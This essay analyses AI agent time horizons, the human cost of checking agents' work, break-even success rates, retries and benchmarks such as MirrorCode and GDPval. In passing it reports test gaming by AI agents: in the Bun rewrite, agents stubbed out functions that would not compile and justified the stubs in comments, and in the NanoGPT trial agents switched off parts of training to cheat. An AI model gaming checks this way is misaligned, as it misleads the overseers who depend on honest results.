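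The horizon would fall much further if reviewers rejected a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. Suppose each hour of work has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss. Reviewers would then accept 90 percent of the one-hour tasks that pass the tests, but only 43 percent of the eight-hour ones. Even if agents passed every test, their 50 percent horizon under review could not exceed 6.6 hours unless they also made fewer of these faults.

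METR's two studies offer only weak evidence that the gap grows with task length. About half of the small passing patches in the March study were acceptable and none of the large ones in the August study were, but only four large patches had passed the tests. If reviewers accepted half of such patches on average, they would still reject all four one time in 16. The August reviewers also required patches to include tests, which the March maintainers had to ignore, and they reviewed no human patches that would show how strict they were. The ratios for the five models in the March study add little, because they vary irregularly and each combines short and long tasks.

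OpenAI's figures fit a constant factor somewhat better. If long tasks in real work had many more hidden faults, success should fall faster with length than it does on benchmarks. The October figures imply a slope of 0.66, barely steeper than the slope of about 0.6 for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, but the March figures imply a slope of 1. Researchers also probably delegate a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it, which would hide some of the drop.

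A constant factor is therefore a reasonable working assumption for tasks of up to about eight hours, though nobody has tested it properly. Hardly any of the evidence comes from longer tasks, where early mistakes have more time to spread and reviewers have more to read.

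## When does an agent save time at its 50 percent horizon?

An agent that succeeds half the time saves its user time only if checking a result takes less than half as long as doing the task. To see why, add up the human hours. A person gives a task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is no good. Let p be the chance of success, V the checking time and L the task length. The person checks every time but redoes the task only after a failure, so on average they spend

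$$V + (1-p)L$$

Without the agent they would spend L. The agent saves time if the first amount is smaller than L, which simplifies to

$$p > \frac{V}{L}$$

The break-even success rate therefore equals the checking ratio. If a check takes 20 percent as long as the task, an agent saves time when its success rate is above 20 percent. At the 50 percent horizon, p is one half, so the agent saves time only if V is less than half of L.

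In this formula, p is the share of results that the reviewer would accept. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, so a success rate from automatic grading can easily be twice as high as p.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did almost the same calculation with reported times in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of computer-based professional work. Experts estimated that its 220 public tasks took them an average of 404 minutes each, and an expert grader needed 109 minutes to assess an AI model's version. The checking ratio is 27 percent, so a model has to succeed on slightly more than 27 percent of tasks to save time, because its running time also counts.

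| Model | Graders preferred its work | Speedup without review | Speedup with one try | Speedup with unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as the experts. But when an expert had to assess each result and redo the bad ones, the whole process was only 12 percent faster than working without AI, and with GPT-4o it was slower.

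These models are old now. The standard was also strict, because a result counted as a success only if graders preferred it to an expert's. Other experts rated only about 29 percent of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic. A firm that accepted all of GPT-5's other results would have a success rate of about 82 percent and a speedup of about 2.2. So the choice of standard matters more here than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

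For a month-long task (167 hours), the values assumed earlier give break-even success rates of 4 percent if β is 0.7, 20 percent if β is 1, and 93 percent if β is 1.3. If an agent completes one such task in ten, its user spends an average of about 158 hours per task when β is 0.7, saving nine hours. The average rises to 184 hours when β is 1 and 305 hours when β is 1.3, nearly twice as long as without the agent.

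The bar is lower in workplaces where somebody reviews everything anyway. If a colleague's version would need the same check, doing the task without the agent costs L + V, and the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{V}{L+V}$$

The bar then drops from 93 percent to 48. At the 50 percent horizon, the agent saves time as long as checking its work takes less time than doing the task. Patwardhan et al. leave out the review of human work, although they say it would be common for such tasks. A colleague's work is probably quicker to review than an agent's, since you can ask the colleague why they did something and already know roughly how far to trust them, so the true bar should lie between the values the two formulas give.

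### How long can the task be?

The usable horizon is the length of the longest task on which having an agent try and a human check the result still saves human time. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, so the usable horizon is the task length at which the success rate on METR's curve falls to the checking ratio.

Take an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, about what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, and suppose its 80 percent horizon is one fifth as long, or 2.4 hours. That ratio is typical, since Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. It makes the slope of the curve about 0.86. With 12 minutes of checking for a one-hour task, the usable horizon is the L that solves

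$$\frac{1}{1+(L/12)^{0.86}} = 0.2\,L^{\beta-1}$$

If β is 1, the usable horizon is 60 hours. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if an agent's 50 percent horizon is 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon is one fifth of that, its 20 percent horizon is five times as long, or 60 hours. The usable horizon falls to about 15 hours if β is 1.3 and rises to about 760 hours, or four and a half months of full-time work, if β is 0.7.

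The table shows how many hours the user saves per task on average. Negative numbers are hours lost.

| Task length | Chance of success | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 hours | 72% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 12 hours | 50% | 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 24 hours | 36% | 6.7 | 3.7 | −3.9 |
| 60 hours | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | −29 |
| 167 hours | 9% | 8.5 | −18 | −139 |

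At its 50 percent horizon this agent saves time in all three cases, but with a β of 1.3 it saves less than an hour on a 12-hour task. With that β it saves the most time, 1.8 hours, on tasks of about six hours. The checking ratio for a β of 1.3 reaches one half at 21 hours, so an agent with a longer 50 percent horizon would waste time on tasks at its horizon, though it would still be useful on shorter ones.

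The average saving at the usable horizon is zero, so it is a poor target for task length. With a β of 1, the average saving peaks at just under four hours, on tasks of about 19 hours. A user who gave the agent 60-hour tasks would spend 12 hours checking each result, then do four out of five of the tasks by hand, and would save no time on average.

These figures assume that the reviewer is never wrong, that attempts cost nothing, that every failure means starting from scratch, and that METR's curve still holds beyond the longest tasks in its suite. They also depend on the invented figure of 12 minutes. Translation suggested a checking ratio between 15 and 60 percent, and with a β of 1 the usable horizon is 90 hours at the low end of that range and 7.5 hours at the high end. If reviewers accept only half of the results that pass the tests, the usable horizon falls from 60 hours to 19 with a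 β of 1, and from 15 hours to about five with a β of 1.3.

V is also an average over good and bad results. At 60 hours the agent fails four times out of five, so most checks end in a rejection, and rejections can be quick. If accepting a result takes 12 hours but rejecting one takes only two, the average check takes four hours, and the user saves an average of eight hours on a task where the simple formula gives no gain. The user gets this saving only if failures are obvious, and a month of analysis built on the wrong data may take as long to reject as to accept.

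Since so much depends on V, someone modeling agent economics can settle the question by choosing a convenient value. Suppose a model sets oversight at 15 percent of the task length, up to a maximum of four hours. The maximum applies from 27 hours on, so a month of work gets the same check as a week of work, and the checking ratio for the month is 2.4 percent. On METR's curve, the agent then saves time on tasks of any length, including ones that would take a person ten years. Capping oversight this way means assuming that β is 0 for long tasks, which is the assumption that needs evidence.

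### Ord's half-life

METR's curve is only one way to describe how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simpler one, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its 50 percent horizon h is then a half-life, as with a radioactive atom:

$$p(L) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L/h}$$

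Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth. Ord thought this pattern would make sense if long tasks consist of many subtasks and failing any one of them means failing the whole task, which would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

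Ord changed his mind about the half-life model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which puts an extra exponent on L/h. An exponent of 1 gives Ord's half-life model, and a lower one means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Agents therefore succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

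The table gives the usable horizon under each curve for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, assuming checking takes as long as before.

| Curve | β = 0.7 | β = 1 | β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's, with the 80 percent horizon one fifth as long | 760 h | 60 h | 15 h |
| Ord's half-life | 48 h | 28 h | 14 h |
| Hamilton's, with an exponent of 0.6 | 146 h | 49 h | 15 h |

If checking time grows faster than task length, the choice of curve hardly matters, because success falls to the break-even rate near the 50 percent horizon, where all the curves agree. If it grows more slowly, the answer depends on success rates for tasks much longer than the horizon, where there is hardly any data. METR's curve can give absurd answers there. With the shallower slope of Claude Opus 4.5, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.7 would have a usable horizon of almost 30,000 hours, or 15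 working years. According to Ord, METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but he leans towards Hamilton's because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He treats the question as open.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord's newer conclusion doesn't follow from the data either. Suppose every task has a constant hourly risk of failure, but the risk is higher for some tasks than others. Few of the risky tasks succeed when they are long, so most of the long successes come from the less risky ones, and the combined curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Zhao proves that mixtures like this can produce exactly the curves that METR and Hamilton fitted. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

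The reason for the curve's shape matters a lot to a user who wants to try again after a failure, but it makes no difference for a single attempt.

### Does trying again help?

Retrying would save a lot of time if each attempt had an independent chance of success. On the 12-hour task with a β of 1, each check takes 2.4 hours. A user who kept trying until the agent succeeded would need two checks on average, or 4.8 hours. A user who tried once, then did the work by hand if the agent failed, would spend an average of 8.4 hours. METR (2026), in a survey of ways to measure agents, describes a metric by Erol and colleagues that also treats attempts as independent. This metric, the "cost-of-pass", divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. The last column of the GDPval table is based on the same assumption.

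But an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. A retry saves time only if its chance of success, given that the first attempt failed, is higher than the checking ratio. METR found that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, then two-thirds of the tasks where the first attempt fails are ones it always fails, and a second attempt succeeds on only one in six. That is about 17 percent, so at a checking ratio of 20 percent a retry isn't worth checking, even though the first attempt, with its 50 percent chance of success, is well worth it.

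Other data from METR give almost the same answer. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. He also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that agents have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50 percent horizon. In Zhao's model, that implies a factor of about 1.5 for two runs. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed twice in a row on 41 percent of 12-hour tasks. Since it succeeds the first time on 50 percent, it would succeed and then fail on 9 percent, and it must also fail and then succeed on 9 percent. A second run would therefore succeed on 18 percent of the tasks that the first run failed.

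Further attempts don't help much either. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would fail eight in a row on only one task in 256. With the mix of tasks assumed for GPT-5, it would fail all eight on about a third of tasks. If checking each result takes 20 percent as long as doing the task, a person who checks all eight spends 1.6 times as long as the task would have taken.

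In practice, people rarely retry with the same request. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would change the prompt to fix the errors, which probably raises the chance of success, and would get quicker at reviewing. A second attempt that follows a useful comment could easily be worth checking. But writing the comment requires finding out what went wrong, which can take longer than deciding the result is unusable.

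### Missed errors and repairs

Errors that a reviewer misses can cancel out the time an agent saves. In the 12-hour task above, half the results are bad and each check takes 2.4 hours. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of the bad results, they redo 40 percent of the tasks instead of 50, and their average time per task falls from 8.4 hours to 7.2. But 10 percent of the tasks go out with a fault. If each fault takes 48 hours to deal with later, the average rises to 12 hours and the agent saves no time.

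*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, calls this the break-even defect cost. Here it is four times the length of the task. A missed error in a draft memo will probably waste much less time than that, while one in a payment system could waste far more.

Missed errors are a bigger problem on tasks beyond the 50 percent horizon. At 12 hours, half the results are good, and 17 percent of those accepted by a reviewer who catches 80 percent of bad results are faulty. At 60 hours, only a fifth of the results are good, and 44 percent of those the same reviewer accepts are faulty. To get back to 17 percent, the reviewer would have to catch 95 percent of the bad ones. This is a good reason to distrust very long usable horizons, which depend on picking out a few good results from many bad ones.

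*Counting the Bandages* borrows a model from the theory of search, in which each extra hour of checking finds the same share of the remaining errors. Checking time is then proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the error rate falls, so cutting the share of bad results from 50 percent to 1 percent takes about 1.7 times as long as cutting it from 10 percent to 1 percent. If people always stop at the same error rate, a better agent shortens the check but doesn't improve the final product. In this model V falls as p rises, whereas the calculations above keep V fixed.

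The worker checking the output may also have less to lose from a mistake than the employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models the worker's and the employer's losses from a failure separately. A worker who bears only a small part of the damage can save time by checking less carefully than the employer would like, and this would appear in a time log as a productivity gain.

Repairs push the result in the agent's favor. If fixing a failed result takes a fraction r of the time needed to do the task from scratch, the average human time is

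$$V + (1-p)\,rL$$

METR's staff estimated that repairing patches that had passed the tests takes about a third as long as the original work. With r at one third and a checking ratio (V/L) of 20 percent, an agent whose work always needs repair still cuts the time by almost half. Machine translation saves time in the same way. Whenever V/L and r add up to less than 1, an agent saves time whatever its success rate.

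The value of r probably doesn't stay at one third for long tasks. In his list of caveats for METR, Kwa writes that even if an improved agent needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If failures fell from 40 percent of tasks to 20 percent while the average repair went from three hours to six, the time spent on repairs wouldn't change.

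### Why so many short tasks remain

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025), a researcher at Epoch AI, asks why people still wrote their own emails when the best agents at the time had horizons of about an hour and most emails take less than an hour to write. Ho gives three reasons: horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, many tasks need a success rate far above 50 percent, and agents lack context.

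The value of p depends on the kind of work. As an extreme example, Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which a horizon measured on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s. Nobody could have used that horizon to decide whether to delegate other work, such as accounting, to a computer.

When an agent lacks context, the user has to spend time explaining the task before it starts. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* gives a rule of thumb for delegation that weighs the time you would need to do the task yourself against the chance of success and the time it takes to make the request, wait and evaluate the result. For short tasks, making the request can take the most time of these three steps. Suppose an email takes five minutes to write. If explaining the background takes two minutes and reading the draft takes one, the agent must succeed 60 percent of the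 time for you to break even. If explaining takes four minutes, delegating saves no time even if the agent always succeeds.

The need for high reliability mostly concerns work that nobody checks. If a person uses every result unchecked and a failure costs C hours, the agent saves time only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{L}{C}$$

If a failure loses 50 times as much time as the task takes, the agent's success rate p has to be above 98 percent for delegating to save time. Kwa gives the same figure for some tasks that are critical and hard to verify, which is one reason he warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon.

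Ho and Kwa are right that tasks well inside the horizon can be a bad fit for an agent. Under the break-even condition, some tasks well beyond it can also be a good fit, if they are quick enough to check. Users can't identify either kind of task from the horizon alone. Kwa says that converting horizons into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when an agent with a given horizon helps them with a task of a given length. He thinks this would take something like screen recordings.

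### Counting money instead of hours

If running the agent costs as much as A hours of the user's pay, the break-even success rate rises to (V + A)/L. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has found that among tasks agents complete, the cost of running an AI relative to a human's doesn't rise with task length. This is encouraging for long tasks, but the finding doesn't cover review or the money spent on failed attempts.

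METR (2026) has proposed a measure in dollars called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent gives better value on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, this measure credits partial progress and accounts for the cost of each attempt.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two leading contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it then had agents try to improve a record from March 2026 in six runs, each with a budget of up to $10,000. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

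Checking had a large effect on these results. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR measured their final versions again. The contest's maintainer judged only about 70 percent of even the best models' changes good enough to include. The Decoder reports that agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

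The expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent as budgets grow, so it no longer works for some problems. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models with human experts on research experiments, found that on four tasks Claude Opus 5.5 did better than people at lower cost, at every budget tested. METR's survey suggests comparing what the agent and the person each spend to reach a fixed score, which still works when the agent is always ahead.

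METR says that spending should ideally include all costs, so the expenditure horizon could include a reviewer's pay. But METR recommends choosing problems where progress is easy to verify. A NanoGPT run, for example, takes less than two minutes, although noise makes many runs necessary. On a problem that needs human judgment, review could cancel much of the agent's advantage. At $150 an hour, an expenditure horizon of $3,000 pays for 20 hours of a person's work, and a maintainer who spent five hours reviewing the agent's changes would use a quarter of that.

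## Do horizons grow fastest where results are easy to check?

Horizons probably grow fastest on work that is easy to check, but researchers have measured them on little else, so there are few comparisons. Easy checking can lengthen horizons by letting developers train a model on far more attempts and by letting an agent find and fix its own mistakes as it works.

### Training and self-correction

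AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. A program that scores an attempt in two seconds can score 10,000 in under six hours. A person who needs 12 minutes per attempt would take 2,000 hours, or a working year.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a law. How easily developers can train AI to do a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His law depends on five conditions:

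1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check, so its checking ratio V/L is close to 0. The ratio is about 1 for adding two 900-digit numbers, because the only way to check the sum is to repeat the addition. It is very large for a new diet, because inventing one can take a minute but testing it takes years.

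Wei overstates how easy it is to check a website like Instagram. He says a layperson can quickly verify that it works, although engineers need years to write it. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or can cope with a million users. The check is quick because it leaves these out, so it meets Wei's second condition (speed) but fails his fourth (close correlation with quality).

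A check that helps in training isn't always available when the model is used. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that include a check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that developers can score only because they have the answers, such as competition maths. A model can learn from thousands of scored maths problems, but it has no answer key for a new one. When a coding task comes with tests, the agent can run them after every change and fix whatever fails.

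Self-correction can greatly lengthen an agent's time horizon, even if the agent makes mistakes just as often. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance, in each hour's worth of work, of making a mistake that is fatal unless fixed. If it fixes none of these mistakes, its 50 percent horizon is 6.6 hours. If tests expose nine out of ten and the agent fixes them, the risk of failure falls to 1 percent an hour and the horizon rises to 69 hours. If tests expose 99 out of 100, the horizon rises to about 690 hours, or four working months.

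### A factor of 20

Ryan Greenblatt made the boldest claim about such tasks in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). For software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, he estimated that 50 percent horizons were about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. He had expected them to be about four times longer. As of 1 March, he put the 50 percent horizon on these tasks between a month and several years, and thought the 90 percent horizon was much shorter. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and 20 times that is six working weeks, near the bottom of his range.

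A program can grade METR's tasks too, so automatic grading alone can't explain a factor of 20. Greenblatt thinks the agent's ability to check its own work matters most, and developers' ability to score a task in training seems to matter less. He also says many of the tasks still unsolved in METR's suite aren't typical software engineering.

If an agent can run a test, its user usually can too, so the tasks with the longest horizons should also be among the easiest for people to check. The exception is when the agent writes the tests itself, as it often does in the approach Greenblatt describes. The user then has to decide whether the tests cover the right things.

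His evidence includes other people's demonstrations and his own trials, for which he wrote software that coordinates several agents. The table lists his estimates of how long the agents' work would have taken a human.

| Task | Work done | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two software projects, each taking perhaps 3 to 30 person-years | 3 to 12 months | Poor code quality, bugs and missing features |
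| Improving something in AI research that was already well optimized | A few days to just over a week | Few good ideas |
| Parts of small AI safety projects | A day to a few weeks | Poor judgment |

These results are impressive, but they aren't horizons, because a horizon counts only finished tasks. Three to 12 months of useful work is between 1 and 33 percent of a project that takes 3 to 30 years. Greenblatt also didn't name the projects, so nobody else can check how good the programs are.

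The AI research task was also easy to verify, but the agents achieved only about a week's worth of progress, mostly because they spent their time on small adjustments. Easy checking helps an agent improve a solution step by step, but it helps much less when the agent needs a better idea.

For the trials, Greenblatt spent one or two hours writing guidance, much of which he could reuse, and he had to remind the agents to keep going and to clean up their code. He expects that 15 minutes of tips every day or so would be well worth the time. He doesn't say how long he spent assessing the quality of the finished programs, which is the part that would count as the checking cost V.

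### How the forecast stands

Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 goes well beyond his trials. He expected a 50 percent horizon of years to decades on these tasks, but a 90 percent horizon closer to hours or days.

In late November it was still unclear whether the forecast was right. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer suite. Twenty times that is about five months, and a horizon of two years would require a factor of 100. Already in the spring, Greenblatt thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He expected horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially, because an agent that notices and repairs all its mistakes can keep going indefinitely. But a horizon of years is very hard to confirm, because it requires testing on a varied set of tasks that take people years and counting the failures as well as the successes.

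Even if he is right, people would still have to check most of the long results. By METR's formula, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one working year and a 90 percent horizon of one day would fail 27 percent of month-long tasks.

### Rebuilding programs without their code

The benchmark closest to Greenblatt's description is *MirrorCode*, which the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and see some of the tests. The 25 programs include compression tools, programming-language interpreters and software for biologists.

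Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which check that the rebuilt program produces exactly the same output as the original. On average, 34 percent of the tests are hidden from the agent. The hidden tests catch an agent that just stores the right answers to the visible ones in a table. A rebuilt program counts as a solution only if it passes every test.

One of the programs is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would take between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At $150 an hour, the engineer would cost between $12,000 and $102,000.

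The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and got one rare case wrong, which counts as a failure under MirrorCode's rule. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, and most users would probably agree.

In the longest run that Epoch AI describes, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI cites this run to show how much computing it allows, not as an example of success. Its regularly updated leaderboard has tighter limits, with seven days per attempt. There, Epoch AI scores each model by how often it passes every test. Each model gets the 15 larger programs in two programming languages each, with three attempts at each version. No model has fully solved the benchmark.

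The models may also have memorized some of the answers, since all the programs are open source and their code was probably in the training data. But agents rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized, and failed to rebuild others that they apparently had memorized. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

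MirrorCode shows how much human time a good set of tests can save. At 400 lines an hour, reading gotree's 16,000 lines takes 40 hours, or 6 to 50 percent of the time an engineer would need to write them. If a third of the 2,001 tests are hidden and a rebuilt program passes all the hidden ones, you can be 95 percent confident, without reading any code, that it fails in fewer than 0.5 percent of similar cases. That bound may not hold for real use, because nobody picked the tests at random from what users do. The tests also check only output, so a program that no human could maintain would still pass.

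As with Bun, an existing program defines the right answers. A copy can be valuable, for example if it is faster or safer, but most month-long projects have no original to copy.

The full title of *ProgramGym* (2026) describes training environments for agents that reproduce programs. If companies train on such tasks, scores on MirrorCode could soon rise much faster than agents' ability to write new programs.

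### What Bun's tests missed

When Sumner's agents translated Bun into Rust, they had the old code as well as the old tests. This made it an easier kind of task than gotree, though a far larger one. They also had a steady measure of progress, as in Wei's fifth condition. Sumner reports that the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May, the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

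Those tests missed some bugs, which is partly why Sumner wanted the translation. The old version of Bun had passed them too, but it still had memory errors that sometimes crashed it. He lists 13 bugs fixed in a single release as a small sample, all of which the million or so automatic checks had evidently missed.

Rust's compiler rejects many errors of this kind, but only in code that keeps its safety rules on. Sumner wanted the new code to stay close to the old, so parts of it turn these rules off, and his team plans to reduce those parts over time. The compiler accepted one mistake that would have released the same piece of memory twice, and one of his AI reviewers found it.

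Agents also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject code that needed such a comment, and the problem disappeared within a few hours, but somebody had to notice it first. As Keles points out, a machine can check only the facts that a person chose to write down, and two people would rarely write the same tests for the same system.

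The tests couldn't show whether Bun's team could maintain a million new lines. Sumner dealt with this partly by keeping the old structure, which the team already knew. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* highlights the preparation. Sumner first spent three hours discussing with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

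Real use was another check. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public, which supports the claim that people were already using it. Users run into many situations that no test covers, but this means they are doing some of the checking, and the time they lose to any bugs isn't counted in Sumner's 11 days.

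### One long task or many short ones?

A task that takes a person a year may consist of thousands of small tasks. At one point the Bun translation had about 16,000 compiler errors, and Sumner divided them among 64 copies of Claude. METR wouldn't call a thousand separate maths problems a long task, and fixing thousands of separate errors isn't very different.

A serious objection to Greenblatt's factor of 20 is that total hours are not the best measure of a task's length. A better measure assumes that you can hire as many people as you like, but each must leave the project after a fixed time. The task's length is then the shortest such time that still lets them finish it. Greenblatt has accepted that on this measure the horizon for his tasks may be only a few days.

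The gotree figures are consistent with this. Dividing 2 to 17 weeks by 40 commands gives 2 to 17 hours per command, and the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6 on its own suite is within that range. However, the commands share code, and Epoch AI says that an agent has to work out a structure for the whole program instead of translating it piece by piece. The task's true length is therefore probably between that of one command and that of the whole toolkit.

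Which description is right won't matter to people who only want a copy of gotree, but it matters for predicting what agents can do on projects that nobody can split up, such as a long investigation in which each result determines the next experiment. An agent that can rebuild a 17-week program might fail at a three-day investigation of that kind.

Work that splits into independent parts is also easier to check, which makes the benefit of easy checking harder to measure. If agents do well on such work, the reason could be the checking, the splitting or both. Researchers could separate the two effects by running agents on projects with excellent tests but interdependent parts, and on modular projects with no tests.

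### Easy to grade, still difficult

Visual computer use fits poorly with a simple version of verifier's law. A program can often check whether an agent has booked the right flight or changed the right setting. Yet METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that horizons on such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks. The July 2025 study estimated horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

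| Kind of task | 50 percent horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 percent of the failures that researchers examined on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks. METR notes that this may not explain the low scores on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a screenshot.

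Greenblatt's distinction doesn't explain this exception to the law. An agent taking a multiple-choice science exam has no test to run on its answers either, yet horizons on those questions were relatively long. A better explanation is that models were bad at using screens. Easy grading gives developers a way to train a skill, but they can't use it to predict how long the training will take.

The growth rates fit the law better. A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software but improving at about the same rate. Driving improved much more slowly, and it is also harder to check, because serious failures are rare and it takes many miles to find out whether a new version has fewer of them. But driving differs from coding in too many other ways for this one case to prove much.

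The computer-use figures are rough. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR had to assume how quickly success falls with task length, and it extrapolated many horizons beyond the tasks people had timed. The data are also from early 2025, so the gap could be very different today.

### Work that needs judgment

Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks in METR's November 2026 update that no program can grade well. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers judged the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

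A success rate of zero gives no 50 percent horizon, however short the task. How bad the result is depends partly on how many designs the researchers saw and how strict they were. Ten rejections in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 percent, while a hundred would rule out anything above about 3 percent. In METR's March study, maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so some human-designed tests would presumably fail too.

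Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

Both results concern how good the models are now, but only repeated measurements can show how fast they are improving. Greenblatt has the impression that judgment is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities. One explanation he offers is that judgment comes mainly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, where progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

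Suppose horizons double every four months on work that is easy to check and every 12 months on work that needs judgment. After two years, the first would have grown 64-fold and the second fourfold. A chart made only from easy-to-check tasks would show the 64-fold growth.

### How benchmarks select their tasks

Benchmark designers have good reason to choose tasks that are easy to check, because they need to score thousands of attempts cheaply and consistently. Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that models have solved most of them. He takes this as support for his law. But if nearly every benchmark uses tasks that are easy to check, the scores can't show that models improve more slowly on tasks that are hard to check.

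METR raises the same problem about its own study. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and people may prefer to build benchmarks for skills that seem likely to improve soon. METR couldn't tell whether horizons on real tasks are only shorter by a constant factor or also grow more slowly. *METR Time Horizons* likewise suggests that the fast recent trend might be an artifact of measuring coding, which AI companies focus on.

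METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index behind this estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and could overstate the real improvement. It added that the estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

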